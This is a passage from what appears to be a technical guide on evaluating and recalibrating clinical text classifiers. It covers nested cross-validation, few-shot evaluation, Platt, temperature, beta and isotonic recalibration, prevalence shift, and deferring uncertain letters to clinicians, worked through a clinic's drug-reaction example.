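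Cross-validation can overstate performance when the same cases were already used to choose the model's settings. *CaresAI at CT-DEB26* (2026), which looked for dosing errors in clinical trials, chose its models and settings first and then cross-validated them on the combined training and validation data that had guided those choices. Its best model had an AUROC of 0.841 ± 0.007 across five folds. Because of the reused data, the 0.841 may be somewhat too high, and the ± 0.007 is probably too narrow because the folds' training sets overlap.

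Nested cross-validation keeps the test letters out of every decision. It uses one round of cross-validation inside another, and the clinic can add a separate fold for recalibration:

1. Divide the 160 patients into five folds, as before.
2. Set fold 1 aside for testing and fold 2 for recalibration.
3. For each candidate setting, train a model on two of the remaining three folds (96 letters) and test it on the third (48 letters). Rotate until all three have served as the test fold, and choose the setting with the lowest log loss.
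4. Train a new model with that setting on all three folds (144 letters).
5. Apply this model to fold 2 and use the 48 probabilities and labels to fit the recalibration.
6. Apply the model and its recalibration to fold 1, and store the 48 corrected probabilities.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 with each of the other folds as the test fold, using the next fold for recalibration each time.
8. Pool the 240 stored probabilities and measure their calibration.
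9. To build the model for use, set one fold aside for recalibration and apply steps 3 to 5 to the other four.

With eight candidate settings, each round requires training 24 models to choose a setting and one more using that setting, for a total of 125 models over the five rounds. The result describes the entire procedure, including the choice of settings and the recalibration. The chosen setting may differ between rounds without invalidating the test, but if the choices vary widely, the clinic has too few letters to tell the settings apart.

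*Leakage-aware calibrated decision-level fusion for mental-health text classification* (2026) similarly divides its validation data into five folds, so that its corrections and choice of models are never judged on the records used to tune them. It then applies the same selection rule to the full validation set to choose the system for deployment.

Under the strict separation, each model in the outer rounds trains on only 144 letters, and each recalibration relies on 9 or 10 positives. *Spline-Based Probability Calibration* (2018) describes a method that uses more of the data for both steps. The clinic would divide the 192 letters outside the test fold into four parts and score each part with a model trained on the other three. It would fit the recalibration to the resulting 192 probabilities and then retrain the model on all 192 letters. The drawback is that the recalibration comes from slightly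 different models than the one it will correct. The paper found this harmless with five folds, but models trained on 144 and 192 letters may differ more than models trained on large datasets. The outer test would show whether the combination works, as long as the test fold isn't used for training or recalibration.

The methods compare as follows for the clinic:

| Method | Models trained | Training letters per model | What it evaluates | Variation it shows |
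|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out set | 1 | 160 | The model in use | Test letters |
| Five-fold cross-validation | 5 | 192 | The average model trained on 192 letters | Mostly test letters |
| The same, repeated 20 times | 100 | 192 | The same average, more precisely | Also the division into folds and the seed |
| Bootstrap, 200 samples | 200 | About 152 different | The average model trained on a resampled dataset | Training and test letters together |
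| Nested, eight settings | 125 | 144 | The whole procedure | Mostly test letters |

A clinic that writes one prompt without examples, and doesn't revise it after seeing results, can test that prompt on all 240 letters instead of dividing them.

### Testing a few-shot method

Suppose another department wants the same kind of classifier but can label only 20 letters. To estimate how well it would work, the clinic can draw 20 of its own letters, train or prompt a model with them, and test it on letters from other patients. The result may depend heavily on which 20 letters are drawn, so one draw is not enough. The clinic might make ten draws and train three models with different seeds on each. Differences among the three models from one draw come from randomness in training. If the averages for the ten draws differ by more than that randomness can explain, the choice of letters matters. For a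 prompted model, the clinic can vary the order of the examples instead of the seed.

The draws should reflect the proportions that the other department will find. Many few-shot studies use the same number of examples from every category, which is unrealistic when one category is rare. If 20% of the department's letters are positive and it labels ten at random, there is about a one in ten chance that it finds no positives. *Few-Shot, Now for Real* (Silva-Rodríguez, Shakeri and colleagues, 2025) measured the difference for medical image classifiers, averaging over 20 random draws. With an average of four examples per category, a simple classifier's accuracy fell from 59.0% with balanced examples to 54.4% with realistic ones. A more elaborate method fell from 60.8% to 37.7%, below the 50.1% that the model achieved without any examples. Balanced examples also shift the probabilities, as rebalancing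 does in fine-tuning.

Inverted cross-validation makes the draws systematically, by training on one small fold and testing on all the others. *Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning* (Bigan and Dufour, 2026) uses this method. The clinic could make 12 folds of about 20 letters, train a model on each and test it on the other 220. Any two models would share about 200 test letters but no training letters, so the differences between the 12 results would come mainly from the training letters. In ordinary cross-validation, they come mainly from the test letters. Each test set would also be fairly large, with a noise floor of about 0.06. But the 12 test sets overlap too much to pool, and the spread between results doesn't include the uncertainty from having only these 240 letters.

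### Settings tuned on hidden labels

A few-shot result can be misleading even with many draws of the training examples. A team that trains on 20 letters but uses 1,000 other labelled letters to choose its prompt or settings has used 1,020 labelled letters, so a department with only 20 could not repeat the procedure.

Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, measured how much such hidden labels contribute. They tested nine language models, including GPT-3, on 41 kinds of fact, such as people's birthplaces, with five examples and about 12 possible prompts for each kind. Prompts chosen by cross-validation on the five examples were 5 to 7 percentage points less accurate than the prompts that did best on held-out data. Part of this gap may be luck, because the study seems to have used the same held-out examples to choose the best prompts and to score them.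 But cross-validation wasn't much better than choosing at random. With most of the models, the prompt it chose beat the average prompt only about 56% of the time, and increasing the number of examples to 40 didn't consistently help.

Cross-validation was no better at choosing settings for fine-tuning. Perez and colleagues used 32 examples to choose the length of training and one other setting for a few-shot method called ADAPET. Across eight language tasks, the settings chosen by cross-validation scored 73.0 on average, compared with 73.9 for the average setting and 77.2 for the best. A preliminary analysis suggested that reliably choosing better-than-average settings would take several thousand examples.

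Those experiments measured accuracy on older models, and newer ones are less sensitive to the wording of a prompt. Choosing settings for good calibration is probably even harder, because when 20 letters are divided into ten groups, chance alone produces an ECE of around 0.2. Kong and colleagues' gains from label smoothing depended on hidden labels of this kind.

Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues found in 2025 that researchers testing medical image models still assumed they had an extra set of labelled examples, as large as the training set, for choosing settings. A simple classifier improved more when the team added those examples to the training data and kept the settings fixed than when it used them for tuning. This is a reason for the clinic to fix its settings in advance, based on experience with other datasets. Doing so would also make step 3 of the nested procedure unnecessary and reduce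 the number of models from 125 to 5.

Perez and colleagues recommend that studies report every prompt and setting they considered and count all the labelled examples that influenced any decision. These decisions can be informal. If someone at the clinic rewrites the prompt after reading the model's mistakes on 50 letters, those letters become development data, and the clinic can no longer use them for an unbiased test.

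### Splits by date or hospital

All the methods so far test a model on letters from the same clinic and period as its training letters. In use, the model will classify only later letters. New drugs come into use, staff change their templates, and the share of letters that report a reaction may rise or fall. A random split puts letters from before and after such changes in both the training and test sets, so the test can't measure the effect of the changes.

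Splitting by date imitates real use more closely than splitting at random. The clinic trains on its oldest 160 letters and tests on the newest 80, excluding from training any patient who also appears in the test set. A random split would have missed the poor accuracy that Mijatović and colleagues found on newer Cochrane summaries. However, a test on 80 letters can detect only large changes. The clinic's interval for the O/E ratio is so wide that even a rise of a quarter in the share of positive letters could go undetected.

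A split by hospital tests whether the probabilities remain accurate at hospitals where other doctors write the letters and the mix of patients differs. With letters from several hospitals, a team can leave out each hospital in turn and train on the others. Pooling the predictions then gives most weight to the hospitals with the most letters. *Model validation in machine learning* explains that an average that counts every group equally is more suitable for estimating how the model will do in a new group. But averaging ECE over hospitals has the same problem as averaging it over folds, because small hospitals have higher noise floors. The O/E ratio and calibration slope for each hospital, with their intervals, are more informative and also show whether the probabilities are too high at some hospitals and too low at others.

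## Correcting probabilities with few labelled cases

If a clinic's model ranks letters well but gives poor probabilities, the clinic can correct them without retraining the model. Recalibration uses labelled letters not used in training to fit a curve that converts each of the model's probabilities into a corrected one. The correction depends only on the original probability, so two letters that both had 0.40 get the same corrected probability, even if their texts differ. If the curve always rises, the letters also keep their order. Recalibration can therefore improve calibration but not discrimination.

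### Five corrections

An intercept shift adds the same amount to every logit:

$$\text{logit}\,p' = \text{logit}\,p + a.$$

This multiplies all the odds by $e^a$. The only number to fit is the calibration intercept, which is −0.58 for the clinic.

Temperature scaling divides every logit by one positive number:

$$\text{logit}\,p' = \frac{\text{logit}\,p}{T}.$$

A temperature $T$ above 1 moves probabilities towards 0.5, and one below 1 moves them away. With more than two categories, the method divides each category's logit by $T$ before applying softmax. The analyst picks the $T$ that gives the lowest log loss on the labelled cases, as *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (2022) describes. According to *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), temperature scaling is the simplest and fastest correction and often the most effective.

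Platt scaling fits both a slope and an intercept:

$$\text{logit}\,p' = a + b\cdot\text{logit}\,p.$$

This is the same regression that gives the calibration slope, used here to adjust the probabilities rather than assess them. For the clinic, $a$ is −0.83 and $b$ is 0.56.

Beta calibration fits three numbers, with $a$ and $b$ both positive:

$$\text{logit}\,p' = a\ln p - b\ln(1-p) + c.$$

When $p$ is near 0, $\ln(1-p)$ is also close to 0, so $a$ controls the low probabilities, while $b$ controls the high ones. The formula can therefore correct a model that is overconfident at one end of the scale but not at the other. If $a = b$, the formula becomes Platt scaling, and if $c$ is also 0, it becomes temperature scaling, as *Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation* (2026) points out. Fitting the formula is no harder than fitting Platt scaling, because it is a logistic regression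 with $\ln p$ and $\ln(1-p)$ as its two predictors.

Isotonic regression fits the curve with the smallest squared error among all curves that never fall, without assuming a formula for it. Suppose six letters, ordered from lowest to highest predicted probability, have the outcomes 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. The outcomes fall from 1 to 0 between the third and fourth letters, so the algorithm replaces both with their average, giving corrected probabilities of 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. This procedure is called pool-adjacent-violators (*Classifier Calibration at Scale*, 2026).

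| Correction | Numbers to fit | Labelled letters needed |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept shift | 1 | About 130 to estimate $a$ to within ±0.5 |
| Temperature scaling | 1 | About 120 to estimate $1/T$ to within ±0.3 |
| Platt scaling | 2 | About 240 to estimate the slope to within ±0.3 |
| Beta calibration | 3 | More than Platt scaling |
| Isotonic regression | One per step of the curve | About 2,000 to match Platt scaling in one study |

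The first three estimates assume that the letters resemble the clinic's and that the true probabilities in the three groups are 0.08, 0.25 and 0.70. An error of 0.5 in the intercept is large enough to move a probability of 0.20 to 0.13 or 0.29, depending on its direction.

Some papers, including *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (2026), describe Platt scaling as fitting a logistic curve to the probability itself, so that $\text{logit}\,p' = a + bp$. Kull, Filho and Flach (2017), in *Beta calibration*, warn that this can distort probabilities that are already calibrated. For example, a curve that leaves 0.05, 0.50 and 0.95 unchanged turns 0.20 into 0.12. Fitting the curve to the logits avoids the problem, because a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0 leave every probability unchanged.

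### Why a rare class may need an intercept

Although the clinic's model is overconfident, raising the temperature to $T = 2$ makes its calibration worse, increasing the ECE from 0.0875 to 0.13. The high group's probability falls from 0.95 to 0.81 (its logit halves from 2.94 to 1.47), which is closer to the observed 0.70. But the low group's probability rises from 0.05 to 0.19, well past its observed frequency of 0.08, and the middle group's rises from 0.40 to 0.45. The mean prediction rises from 0.25 to 0.33, even though only 20% of the letters are positive.

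Temperature scaling reduces overconfidence by moving every probability towards 0.5. When positives are rare, most probabilities start below 0.5, as they do for 70 of the 80 letters here, so the average prediction rises. Choosing a better temperature doesn't solve this problem. The table compares several corrections, all fitted to the 80 test letters except the temperature of 2.

| Correction | Low | Middle | High | Mean | Log loss |
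|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.449 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.19 | 0.45 | 0.81 | 0.33 | 0.446 |
| Best temperature, 1.4 | 0.11 | 0.43 | 0.89 | 0.29 | 0.428 |
| Intercept shift | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.435 |
| Platt scaling | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.391 |
| Beta or isotonic | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.391 |

Even the best temperature raises the low group's probability above the clinic's threshold of 0.10, so the clinic would review every letter and lose the benefit of having a model. The intercept shift corrects the mean but makes the low group's probability less accurate. Platt scaling combines the two changes and comes close to all three observed frequencies. Beta calibration and isotonic regression match the frequencies exactly, which is expected because each fits at least three numbers to only three groups.

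Temperature scaling can fail much more badly. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) found that several of the eleven models it tested stated near-certain confidence in their answers but were right about as often as chance. Temperature scaling cannot move a confidence from above 0.5 to below it. On school science questions, it only reduced the ECE of Gemma3-1B from 0.687 to 0.262, while Platt scaling, which has an intercept, reduced it to 0.030.

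### Why flexible corrections overfit

A correction fitted to a few letters also fits their chance features. For a correction with $k$ fitted numbers and $m$ letters, a standard approximation for the resulting increase in log loss on new letters is

$$\frac{k}{2m}.$$

With 48 letters, the error in estimating Platt scaling's two parameters adds about 0.021 to the expected log loss on new letters. Platt scaling lowered the clinic's log loss by 0.058, so it is probably worthwhile, although 0.058 is somewhat optimistic because it was measured on the letters used for fitting. A third parameter would add another 0.010 and barely improve the fit here, since Platt scaling already fits the groups well. If the model were already calibrated, any fitted correction would make it slightly worse on average. These estimates of added loss are too low when there are only a few positives.

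Isotonic regression can add a step wherever the data seem to support one, so a correction meant to reduce overconfidence can produce complete certainty from a single letter. When all the original probabilities differ, the lowest-ranked letter gets a corrected probability of exactly 0 if it is negative, and the highest-ranked letter gets exactly 1 if it is positive. If 8% of the letters ranked lowest and 70% of those ranked highest really report a reaction, the corrected probabilities will include a 0 in 92% of samples and a 1 in 70%.

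*Obtaining Calibrated Probabilities from Boosting* (2012) compared Platt scaling with isotonic regression for correcting the outputs of boosted decision trees, using between 32 and 8,192 cases. Both methods improved the probabilities even with very small sets, but Platt scaling had the lower squared error with fewer than about 2,000 cases.

Results for language models are more mixed. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026), which used mathematics questions, 50 labelled examples reduced ECE substantially, and isotonic regression often reduced it most, but two of the datasets needed more examples for a stable improvement. *Pinocchio* (2026) estimates whether another language model's answer is right. On subjects absent from its training data, its ECE was 0.271 without correction, 0.050 with Platt scaling and 0.080 with isotonic regression.

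Comparisons by ECE favour isotonic regression because ECE doesn't penalise it for giving different cases the same probability. In the tests of stated confidence, isotonic regression reduced an average of 20.2 distinct confidence levels to 5.3, and in the worst cases to one, while Platt scaling kept them all. A single level for every letter is no more useful than a fixed 0.20, but its ECE can be close to zero. With a few dozen positives, Platt scaling on the logits is the better default.

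### Fitting a correction on out-of-fold predictions

The clinic can't fit the correction to the model's training letters. After fine-tuning, the model gives nearly all the positive letters a probability close to 1 and nearly all the negative letters a probability close to 0, so its overconfidence doesn't show on them. *From Uncertainty to Precision* (2024) repeats the usual advice to keep separate sets for training, recalibration and testing. With 240 letters, a separate recalibration fold contains only 9 or 10 positives.

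The clinic can instead fit the correction to out-of-fold predictions, as in the nested cross-validation described earlier, so that each letter's logit comes from a model that did not train on that letter. For the model it will use in practice, the clinic runs five-fold cross-validation on the 240 letters and fits one Platt regression to the resulting 240 logits. It then trains the final model on all 240 letters and applies the regression to that model's logits.

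The correction is now based on 48 positives, and the log loss it is expected to add falls from 0.021 to about 0.004. Because the correction comes from different models than the one it will correct, the clinic should train the final model for the same number of passes as those models, so that its logits have a similar scale. It also shouldn't apply this regression to the average of the five models' probabilities, because averaging already makes them less extreme and the regression would correct the overconfidence twice.

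An unbiased test of the corrected probabilities on the same 240 letters requires the nested splitting described earlier. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) uses a simpler version for outputs that already exist. It fits a Platt regression on one half of the cases, applies it to the other half, and then swaps them. The AUROC changed slightly because the two halves went through different curves. The study also turned off nearly all regularisation, a penalty on large coefficients that common software applies by default. The penalty would have pulled the slope towards 0 and made the corrected probabilities too similar to one another.

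If the prompt contains no examples, the model has not been trained on any of the letters. The clinic can then fit the regression directly to the model's outputs for all 240 letters, and needs cross-validation folds only to test the result.

### Corrections based on 10 to 50 patients

Bigan and Dufour tried recalibration with far fewer cases. They prompted GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, both from 2024, to predict death within 30 days in sepsis (a dataset of 1,205 patients), spread to the lymph nodes in stomach cancer (462 patients), and which of two types of acute leukaemia a patient had (584 patients). The inputs were tables of ages, laboratory values and other measurements written out as text, so the study did not test how well the models read clinical notes. Each prompt included 10, 20 or 50 patients with known outcomes, and the test set always had 400 others. They repeated each test with nine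 separate sets of example patients.

With only ten examples, the models achieved AUROCs between 0.78 and 0.94, but almost all their token probabilities were close to 0 or 1, and the Brier scores were very poor. To correct the probabilities, Bigan and Dufour left out each example patient in turn, predicted that patient's outcome from the others, and fitted a correction to the results. They therefore fitted the correction on the same 10, 20 or 50 patients that served as examples. About 16% of the sepsis patients died, so a set of ten contained one or two deaths, and beta calibration had to estimate three parameters from those ten patients. If a set contained only one death, leaving that patient out removed the only positive example, so they set that patient's probability to 0.5.

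After correction, the Brier scores were about as good as those of the best conventional classifiers. Net benefit, averaged over plausible decision thresholds (such as 0.05 to 0.30 for sepsis), was clearly higher with isotonic regression and beta calibration than with Platt scaling. For stomach cancer and leukaemia, Platt scaling did worse than no correction, because it squeezed all the probabilities into a narrow range. Bigan and Dufour preferred beta calibration because isotonic regression created ties that slightly lowered the AUROC.

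This result seems to contradict the advice to use Platt scaling on small sets, but the version of Platt scaling used may explain it. Suppose two patients have raw probabilities of 0.01 and 0.0001. A Platt curve fitted to probabilities with a coefficient of 4 gives the first patient only 1.04 times the odds of the second, while one fitted to logits with a slope of 0.5 gives the first patient ten times the odds. If Bigan and Dufour used the first version, it would have removed most of the differences among probabilities near 0 and among those near 1, whereas beta calibration keeps these differences because it uses logarithms. Leaving out one patient at a time may also have pushed the predictions closer together. A prompt that omits a positive patient has fewer positive examples, which may lower the prediction for exactly the patients whose predictions should be high.

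The favourable results are averages over nine sets of examples, and the calibration curves varied substantially between sets. A hospital with a single set of ten patients might get a much worse correction, and it would not have 400 test patients with which to detect the problem. Bigan and Dufour work for TinyPred, a company in this field, and their comparison with conventional classifiers favours the language models. They acknowledge that they corrected only the language models' probabilities. They also trained three of the five conventional classifiers with balanced classes, which distorts probabilities.

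### When positives are rarer than in training

If a model moves to a place where reactions are rarer, its probabilities will be too high even if they were right before. When the clinic knows both frequencies, it can calculate the intercept shift instead of fitting it. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a letter reports a reaction are the overall odds multiplied by how much more often such a letter occurs among positives than among negatives. If only the overall frequency changes, from $\pi$ to $\pi'$, then

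$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}.$$

Suppose a model trained on equal numbers of positive and negative letters gives a letter a 0.70 probability of being positive, but only 5% of letters at the new hospital are positive. The original odds are 0.70/0.30 = 2.33, and the correction multiplies them by 0.05/0.95 = 0.053. The new odds are 0.123, a probability of about 0.11. If 20% of the training letters had been positive, as at the clinic, the same 0.70 would become 0.33. The correction would be smaller because 20% is closer to the new hospital's 5%.

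The formula assumes that positive letters at the new hospital resemble those in training, that the same is true of negative letters, and that the original probabilities were calibrated at the training frequency. The first assumption fails if, for instance, reactions appear in fewer letters because the new hospital's doctors mention only severe ones. Positive letters would then be easier to recognise, and their corrected probabilities would be too low.

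The hospital also has to estimate the new frequency. If it labels 100 letters and finds 5 positives, the 95% interval for the frequency runs from 0.02 to 0.11, and the corrected probability could be from 0.05 to 0.23.

*MedJev* shows how large this kind of error can be. Without any local examples, the model predicted whether patients in a Boston hospital would die before discharge. It ranked them very well (AUROC 0.926), but its mean predicted probability of death was 0.312, and only 2.6% died. The difference of 0.286 equals the model's ECE, so the average error accounts for the whole ECE, and no errors in opposite directions cancelled out. The model's formula includes both a temperature and an intercept, but the published settings were 1.07 and 0, respectively.

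Platt scaling on local cases reduced the ECE from 0.272 to 0.024 for readmission within 30 days, from 0.191 to 0.027 for a stay longer than a week, and to 0.007 for mortality. According to the abstract, 50 to 200 labelled examples are enough, but the mortality results don't support 50. With 50 examples, the ECE for mortality was about 0.03, while predicting that nobody will die would give 0.026. A random sample of 50 admissions also has about a one in three chance of containing no deaths, in which case an ordinary Platt regression has no finite solution. With 200 examples, the ECE ranged from 0.014 to 0.064 across the patient-level tasks, so the 0.007 for mortality probably required more than 200.

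### Isotonic regression on pathology reports

In *Natural language processing systems for pathology parsing in limited data environments*, Odisho, Park and colleagues (2020) corrected probabilities for a task closer to the clinic's, extracting 17 details from 3,232 reports on surgically removed prostates. They used boosted trees for details with a few possible values and random forests for details such as tumour volume. They fitted isotonic regression on one tenth of the reports, about 320, and measured ECE on another tenth.

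| Detail | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer around nerves | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| Cancer at the cut edge | 0.15 | 0.013 |
| Tumour volume | 0.221 | 0.021 |
| Prostate weight | 0.278 | 0.033 |
| Cribriform growth pattern | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Benign tissue at the cut edge | 0.007 | 0.019 |
| Secondary Gleason grade | 0.08 | 0.14 |

Isotonic regression worked well where the original error was large, even with far fewer than 2,000 reports. It could do little to improve the probabilities for the growth pattern and the benign tissue, where the ECE was already below 0.01. The increases in error there amount to only three or four reports and may be chance. The increase for the secondary Gleason grade, a score of how aggressive the tumour looks, is more serious. The grade has several possible values, and the method corrects each value's probability separately, then rescales the probabilities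 to add up to 1. The rescaling can undo part of the correction.

The large calibration errors were mostly underconfidence, although Odisho and colleagues describe the extraction models as generally overconfident. The random forest found the right prostate weight in 91% of reports, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.09 of its 0.278 calibration error. The rest must have come from underconfidence. The correction therefore had to make those probabilities more extreme, whereas the clinic needs the opposite correction.

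The "limited data" in the title refers to separate experiments with 16 to 256 training reports. The models that Odisho and colleagues recalibrated seem to have been trained on about 2,066, so the study doesn't show that isotonic regression works when labels are scarce at every stage. The team also examined the most confident apparent error for each of 15 details, and in 10 cases the model was right and the label was wrong. Recalibration can't fix wrong labels, and recalibrating against them lowers confidence in correct answers.

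### Using a correction on different texts

A correction fitted on a larger dataset may not transfer to a clinic's own data. In the MedJev tests, a temperature fitted on MedQA, a set of medical examination questions, was applied to three other sets. The ECE rose from 0.028 to 0.038 on a second set of examination questions, fell from 0.063 to 0.061 on published case vignettes, and rose from 0.071 to 0.112 on harder diagnostic cases. The model was already well calibrated on MedQA, so the adjustment was small, but it still made calibration noticeably worse on the diagnostic cases.

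In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) found that writing style can also change the scale of a model's scores. They studied linear probes, simple classifiers that take a language model's internal activations as input, on the task of judging whether an answer to an examination question was medically correct. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to rewrite 500 questions, each with a right and a wrong answer, in the style of a textbook, a patient, a clinical note and casual online conversation. They then trained probes for four small language models on the textbook versions.

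The ranking was fairly stable. The average AUROC was 0.775 on textbook statements and about 0.10 lower on the other styles. Testing on medical specialties absent from training lowered AUROC by only 0.03, while testing on two other collections of examination questions lowered it by 0.12 and 0.21. The probabilities were much less stable. For Llama-3-8B, the cut-off that best separated right from wrong answers was 0.64 for textbook statements, 0.97 for the patient style, 1.00 for clinical notes and 0.04 for casual language. A hospital that chose a threshold on formal letters could therefore misclassify many hastily written notes, even if the model ranked them reasonably well. Mishra and colleagues did not report calibration by specialty, so the small loss in AUROC doesn't show that the probabilities stay calibrated in a new specialty.

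They also tested Platt scaling and isotonic regression, with about 100 statements for fitting and 100 for testing:

| Style | ECE before | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0.231 | 0.086 | 0.094 |
| Patient | 0.377 | 0.151 | 0.318 |
| Clinical note | 0.356 | 0.135 | 0.215 |
| Casual | 0.400 | 0.166 | 0.308 |
| Average | 0.341 | 0.135 | 0.234 |

Mishra and colleagues suspect that isotonic regression overfitted the small sample. However, it did almost as well as Platt scaling on textbook statements and did worse mainly on the other writing styles. If the team fitted the corrections to textbook statements, as its description of the data split suggests, then isotonic regression's steps worked less well on new styles than Platt scaling's smooth curve. Under either explanation, Platt scaling is the better choice for a clinic with few labels and varied writers.

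The study's threshold for good calibration is an ECE below 0.05, and only one of its 16 combinations of model and style met it after Platt scaling. That threshold is too strict for 100 test statements. If the corrected probabilities fell into three to five groups, a perfectly calibrated probe would have an ECE of roughly 0.06 to 0.09 by chance. The textbook result of 0.086 is therefore compatible with good calibration, but the results for the other styles are probably too high to be due to chance alone.

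A hospital that takes over the clinic's model should label some of its own letters and check the intercept and slope before relying on the old correction. If it can label only a few dozen, it can keep the clinic's slope and fit a new intercept, which leaves one value to estimate instead of two. This is a reasonable compromise when the main change is in the share of positives, but it won't be enough if a new writing style has also changed the spread of the scores.

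Some errors will remain after any of these corrections. For one question about statistics, a probe gave the wrong answer a probability of 1.000 of being correct and the right answer 0.003. Platt scaling changed these to 0.795 and 0.249, which are less extreme, but the wrong answer still has the higher probability. The probes also tended to classify correct statements containing "not" as incorrect, which is worrying for clinical letters, where phrases such as "no rash" and "not a drug reaction" are common.

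## Passing uncertain cases to a clinician

Some letters remain uncertain however well the clinic corrects the model's probabilities. The clinic can use the model to classify only its highest-confidence letters and pass the rest to a clinician. This is called selective prediction or deferral, and the share of letters the model classifies is its coverage.

The simplest way to rank letters is by confidence, the probability of the answer the model chose. With a threshold of 0.5, the clinic's model answers "no reaction" for the low and middle groups and "reaction" for the high group. Twelve of its 80 answers are wrong, an error rate of 15%. Its confidence is 0.60 in the middle group and 0.95 in the other two. If a clinician takes the 20 letters in the middle group, the model gets 7 of the remaining 60 wrong, which lowers its error rate to 11.7%.

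### Plotting error against coverage

A risk-coverage curve shows the error rate among the kept cases at every level of coverage. If the clinic deferred letters at random, the curve would on average stay flat at 15%. The best conceivable curve belongs to an oracle that knows which answers are wrong and defers those first. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, give the oracle's accuracy at coverage $c$ for a model with overall accuracy $a$:

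$$\text{accuracy}(c) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c \le a \\ a/c & \text{if } c > a. \end{cases}$$

With $a = 0.85$, the oracle has no errors left once it has deferred 12 letters. No real method can do this, because some letters are ambiguous even to experts.

The prediction rejection rate (PRR) summarizes the curve in one number. It is the area between the random and model curves divided by the area between the random and oracle curves. Random deferral scores 0, the oracle scores 1, and a ranking worse than random scores below 0. The clinic's model scores 0.21.

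AUROC can also measure how well confidence ranks errors, as the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has lower confidence than a randomly chosen right one. The clinic's model has an AUROC of 0.78 for finding reactions but only 0.60 for finding its own errors. Because there were 12 errors, the 95% interval for the 0.60 runs from about 0.44 to 0.75, so the ranking may be no better than chance.

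### Good ranking with bad calibration, and the reverse

Suppose two models each classify 100 letters and get 86 right. Model A gives 80 letters a confidence of 0.99 and is right on 76 of them. It gives the other 20 letters 0.90 and is right on 10. Model B gives every letter 0.86. Model A's ECE is 0.11 and model B's is 0.

If a clinician has time to review 20 letters, model A is much more useful. Passing on the 20 letters with the lowest confidence leaves 4 errors among the other 80, or 5%. With model B, the 20 letters can only be chosen at random, so the error rate among the rest stays at about 14%. But suppose the clinic wants at most 2% errors and accepts the model's label whenever its confidence is at least 0.98. It then accepts 80 labels from model A, and 5% of them are wrong. It accepts none from model B, which avoids model errors but leaves the clinician to read every letter.

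Strong, Men and Noble (2025), in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*, report a real case in which probabilities ranked answers well without being well calibrated. They classified findings in spinal MRI reports and compared two sets of probabilities. One set came from a small classifier trained on a language model's internal activations, and the other averaged those probabilities with the percentages the model stated. For their largest model, the ECE was 0.02 for the classifier and 0.14 for the average, but accuracy averaged over all deferral rates was 0.997 for both. That measure can differ only slightly between methods when nearly all answers are right.

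Khallaf and Sharoff (2026), in *To Predict or Not to Predict?*, compared uncertainty methods more broadly, using BERT to sort sentences in five languages into simple and complex. The rank correlation between a method's ECE and its AUROC for errors lay between −0.17 and 0, where −1 would mean a lower ECE always went with a better ranking. ECE was therefore almost no help in choosing a method that ranked errors well. Deferring the least certain 10% of sentences raised the F1 score from 0.81 to 0.85. On texts from other sources, the gains were smaller, and F1 sometimes fell.

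### When recalibration changes the ranking

Rabanser and Papernot argue that recalibration with a rising curve does little to improve selective prediction, because it rarely changes the order of the cases. Temperature scaling never changes the order in a yes-or-no task, since it moves 0.05 and 0.95 towards 0.5 by the same amount.

Platt scaling keeps the letters in the same order by probability of a reaction, but its intercept can change their order by confidence. For the clinic, it turns 0.05 into 0.08 and 0.95 into 0.69, so confidence falls to 0.92 in the low group and 0.69 in the high group. The high group drops from joint first place in confidence to last, behind the middle group at 0.74.

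| Letters kept | Error rate, original confidence | Error rate after Platt scaling | Error rate, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 15.0% | 15.0% | 15.0% |
| 70 | 13.6% | 12.9% | 2.9% |
| 60 | 11.7% | 10.8% | 0% |
| 50 | 11.7% | 8.0% | 0% |

When a cut-off falls inside a group, the table averages over random choices from that group. The PRR rises from 0.21 to 0.40 and the AUROC for errors from 0.60 to 0.68. Both gains are somewhat optimistic because the correction comes from the same 80 letters. They occur because the model is more overconfident about one answer than the other, and there would be no gain if it were equally overconfident about both.

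Larger improvements need information that the probability doesn't contain. Rabanser and Papernot recommend ensembles and scores that use features of the case. *L2D-Clinical* (2026) uses features of the text, along with BERT's confidence, in a logistic regression that predicts whether BERT is wrong. The method passes doubtful cases to another model, but they could go to a clinician instead. The paper describes the regression's probabilities as well calibrated, although training with balanced class weights makes errors seem more likely than they are. This does no harm as long as the cut-off is chosen on validation data, as it is in the paper. The clinic would have trouble copying the method, because at an error rate of 15% its 240 letters contain only about 36 errors to learn from.

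### A cut-off based on harms

Like accuracy, the error rate does not reflect the clinic's judgment that a missed reaction is nine times as harmful as a false alarm. If the model handles only the 50 letters in the low group and the rest go to a clinician, the error rate falls to 8%. But the model answers "no reaction" for all 50, so all 4 remaining errors are missed reactions.

Passing uncertain cases to a clinician, known as selective prediction, can worsen results when a condition is rare and the model is usually confident that it is absent. Lechuga López (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction in Multimodal Clinical Condition*, found that selective prediction could substantially worsen results on intensive-care data, even for models with strong standard scores. The models were often uncertain about their correct predictions and certain about their wrong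 ones, particularly for the rarer conditions.

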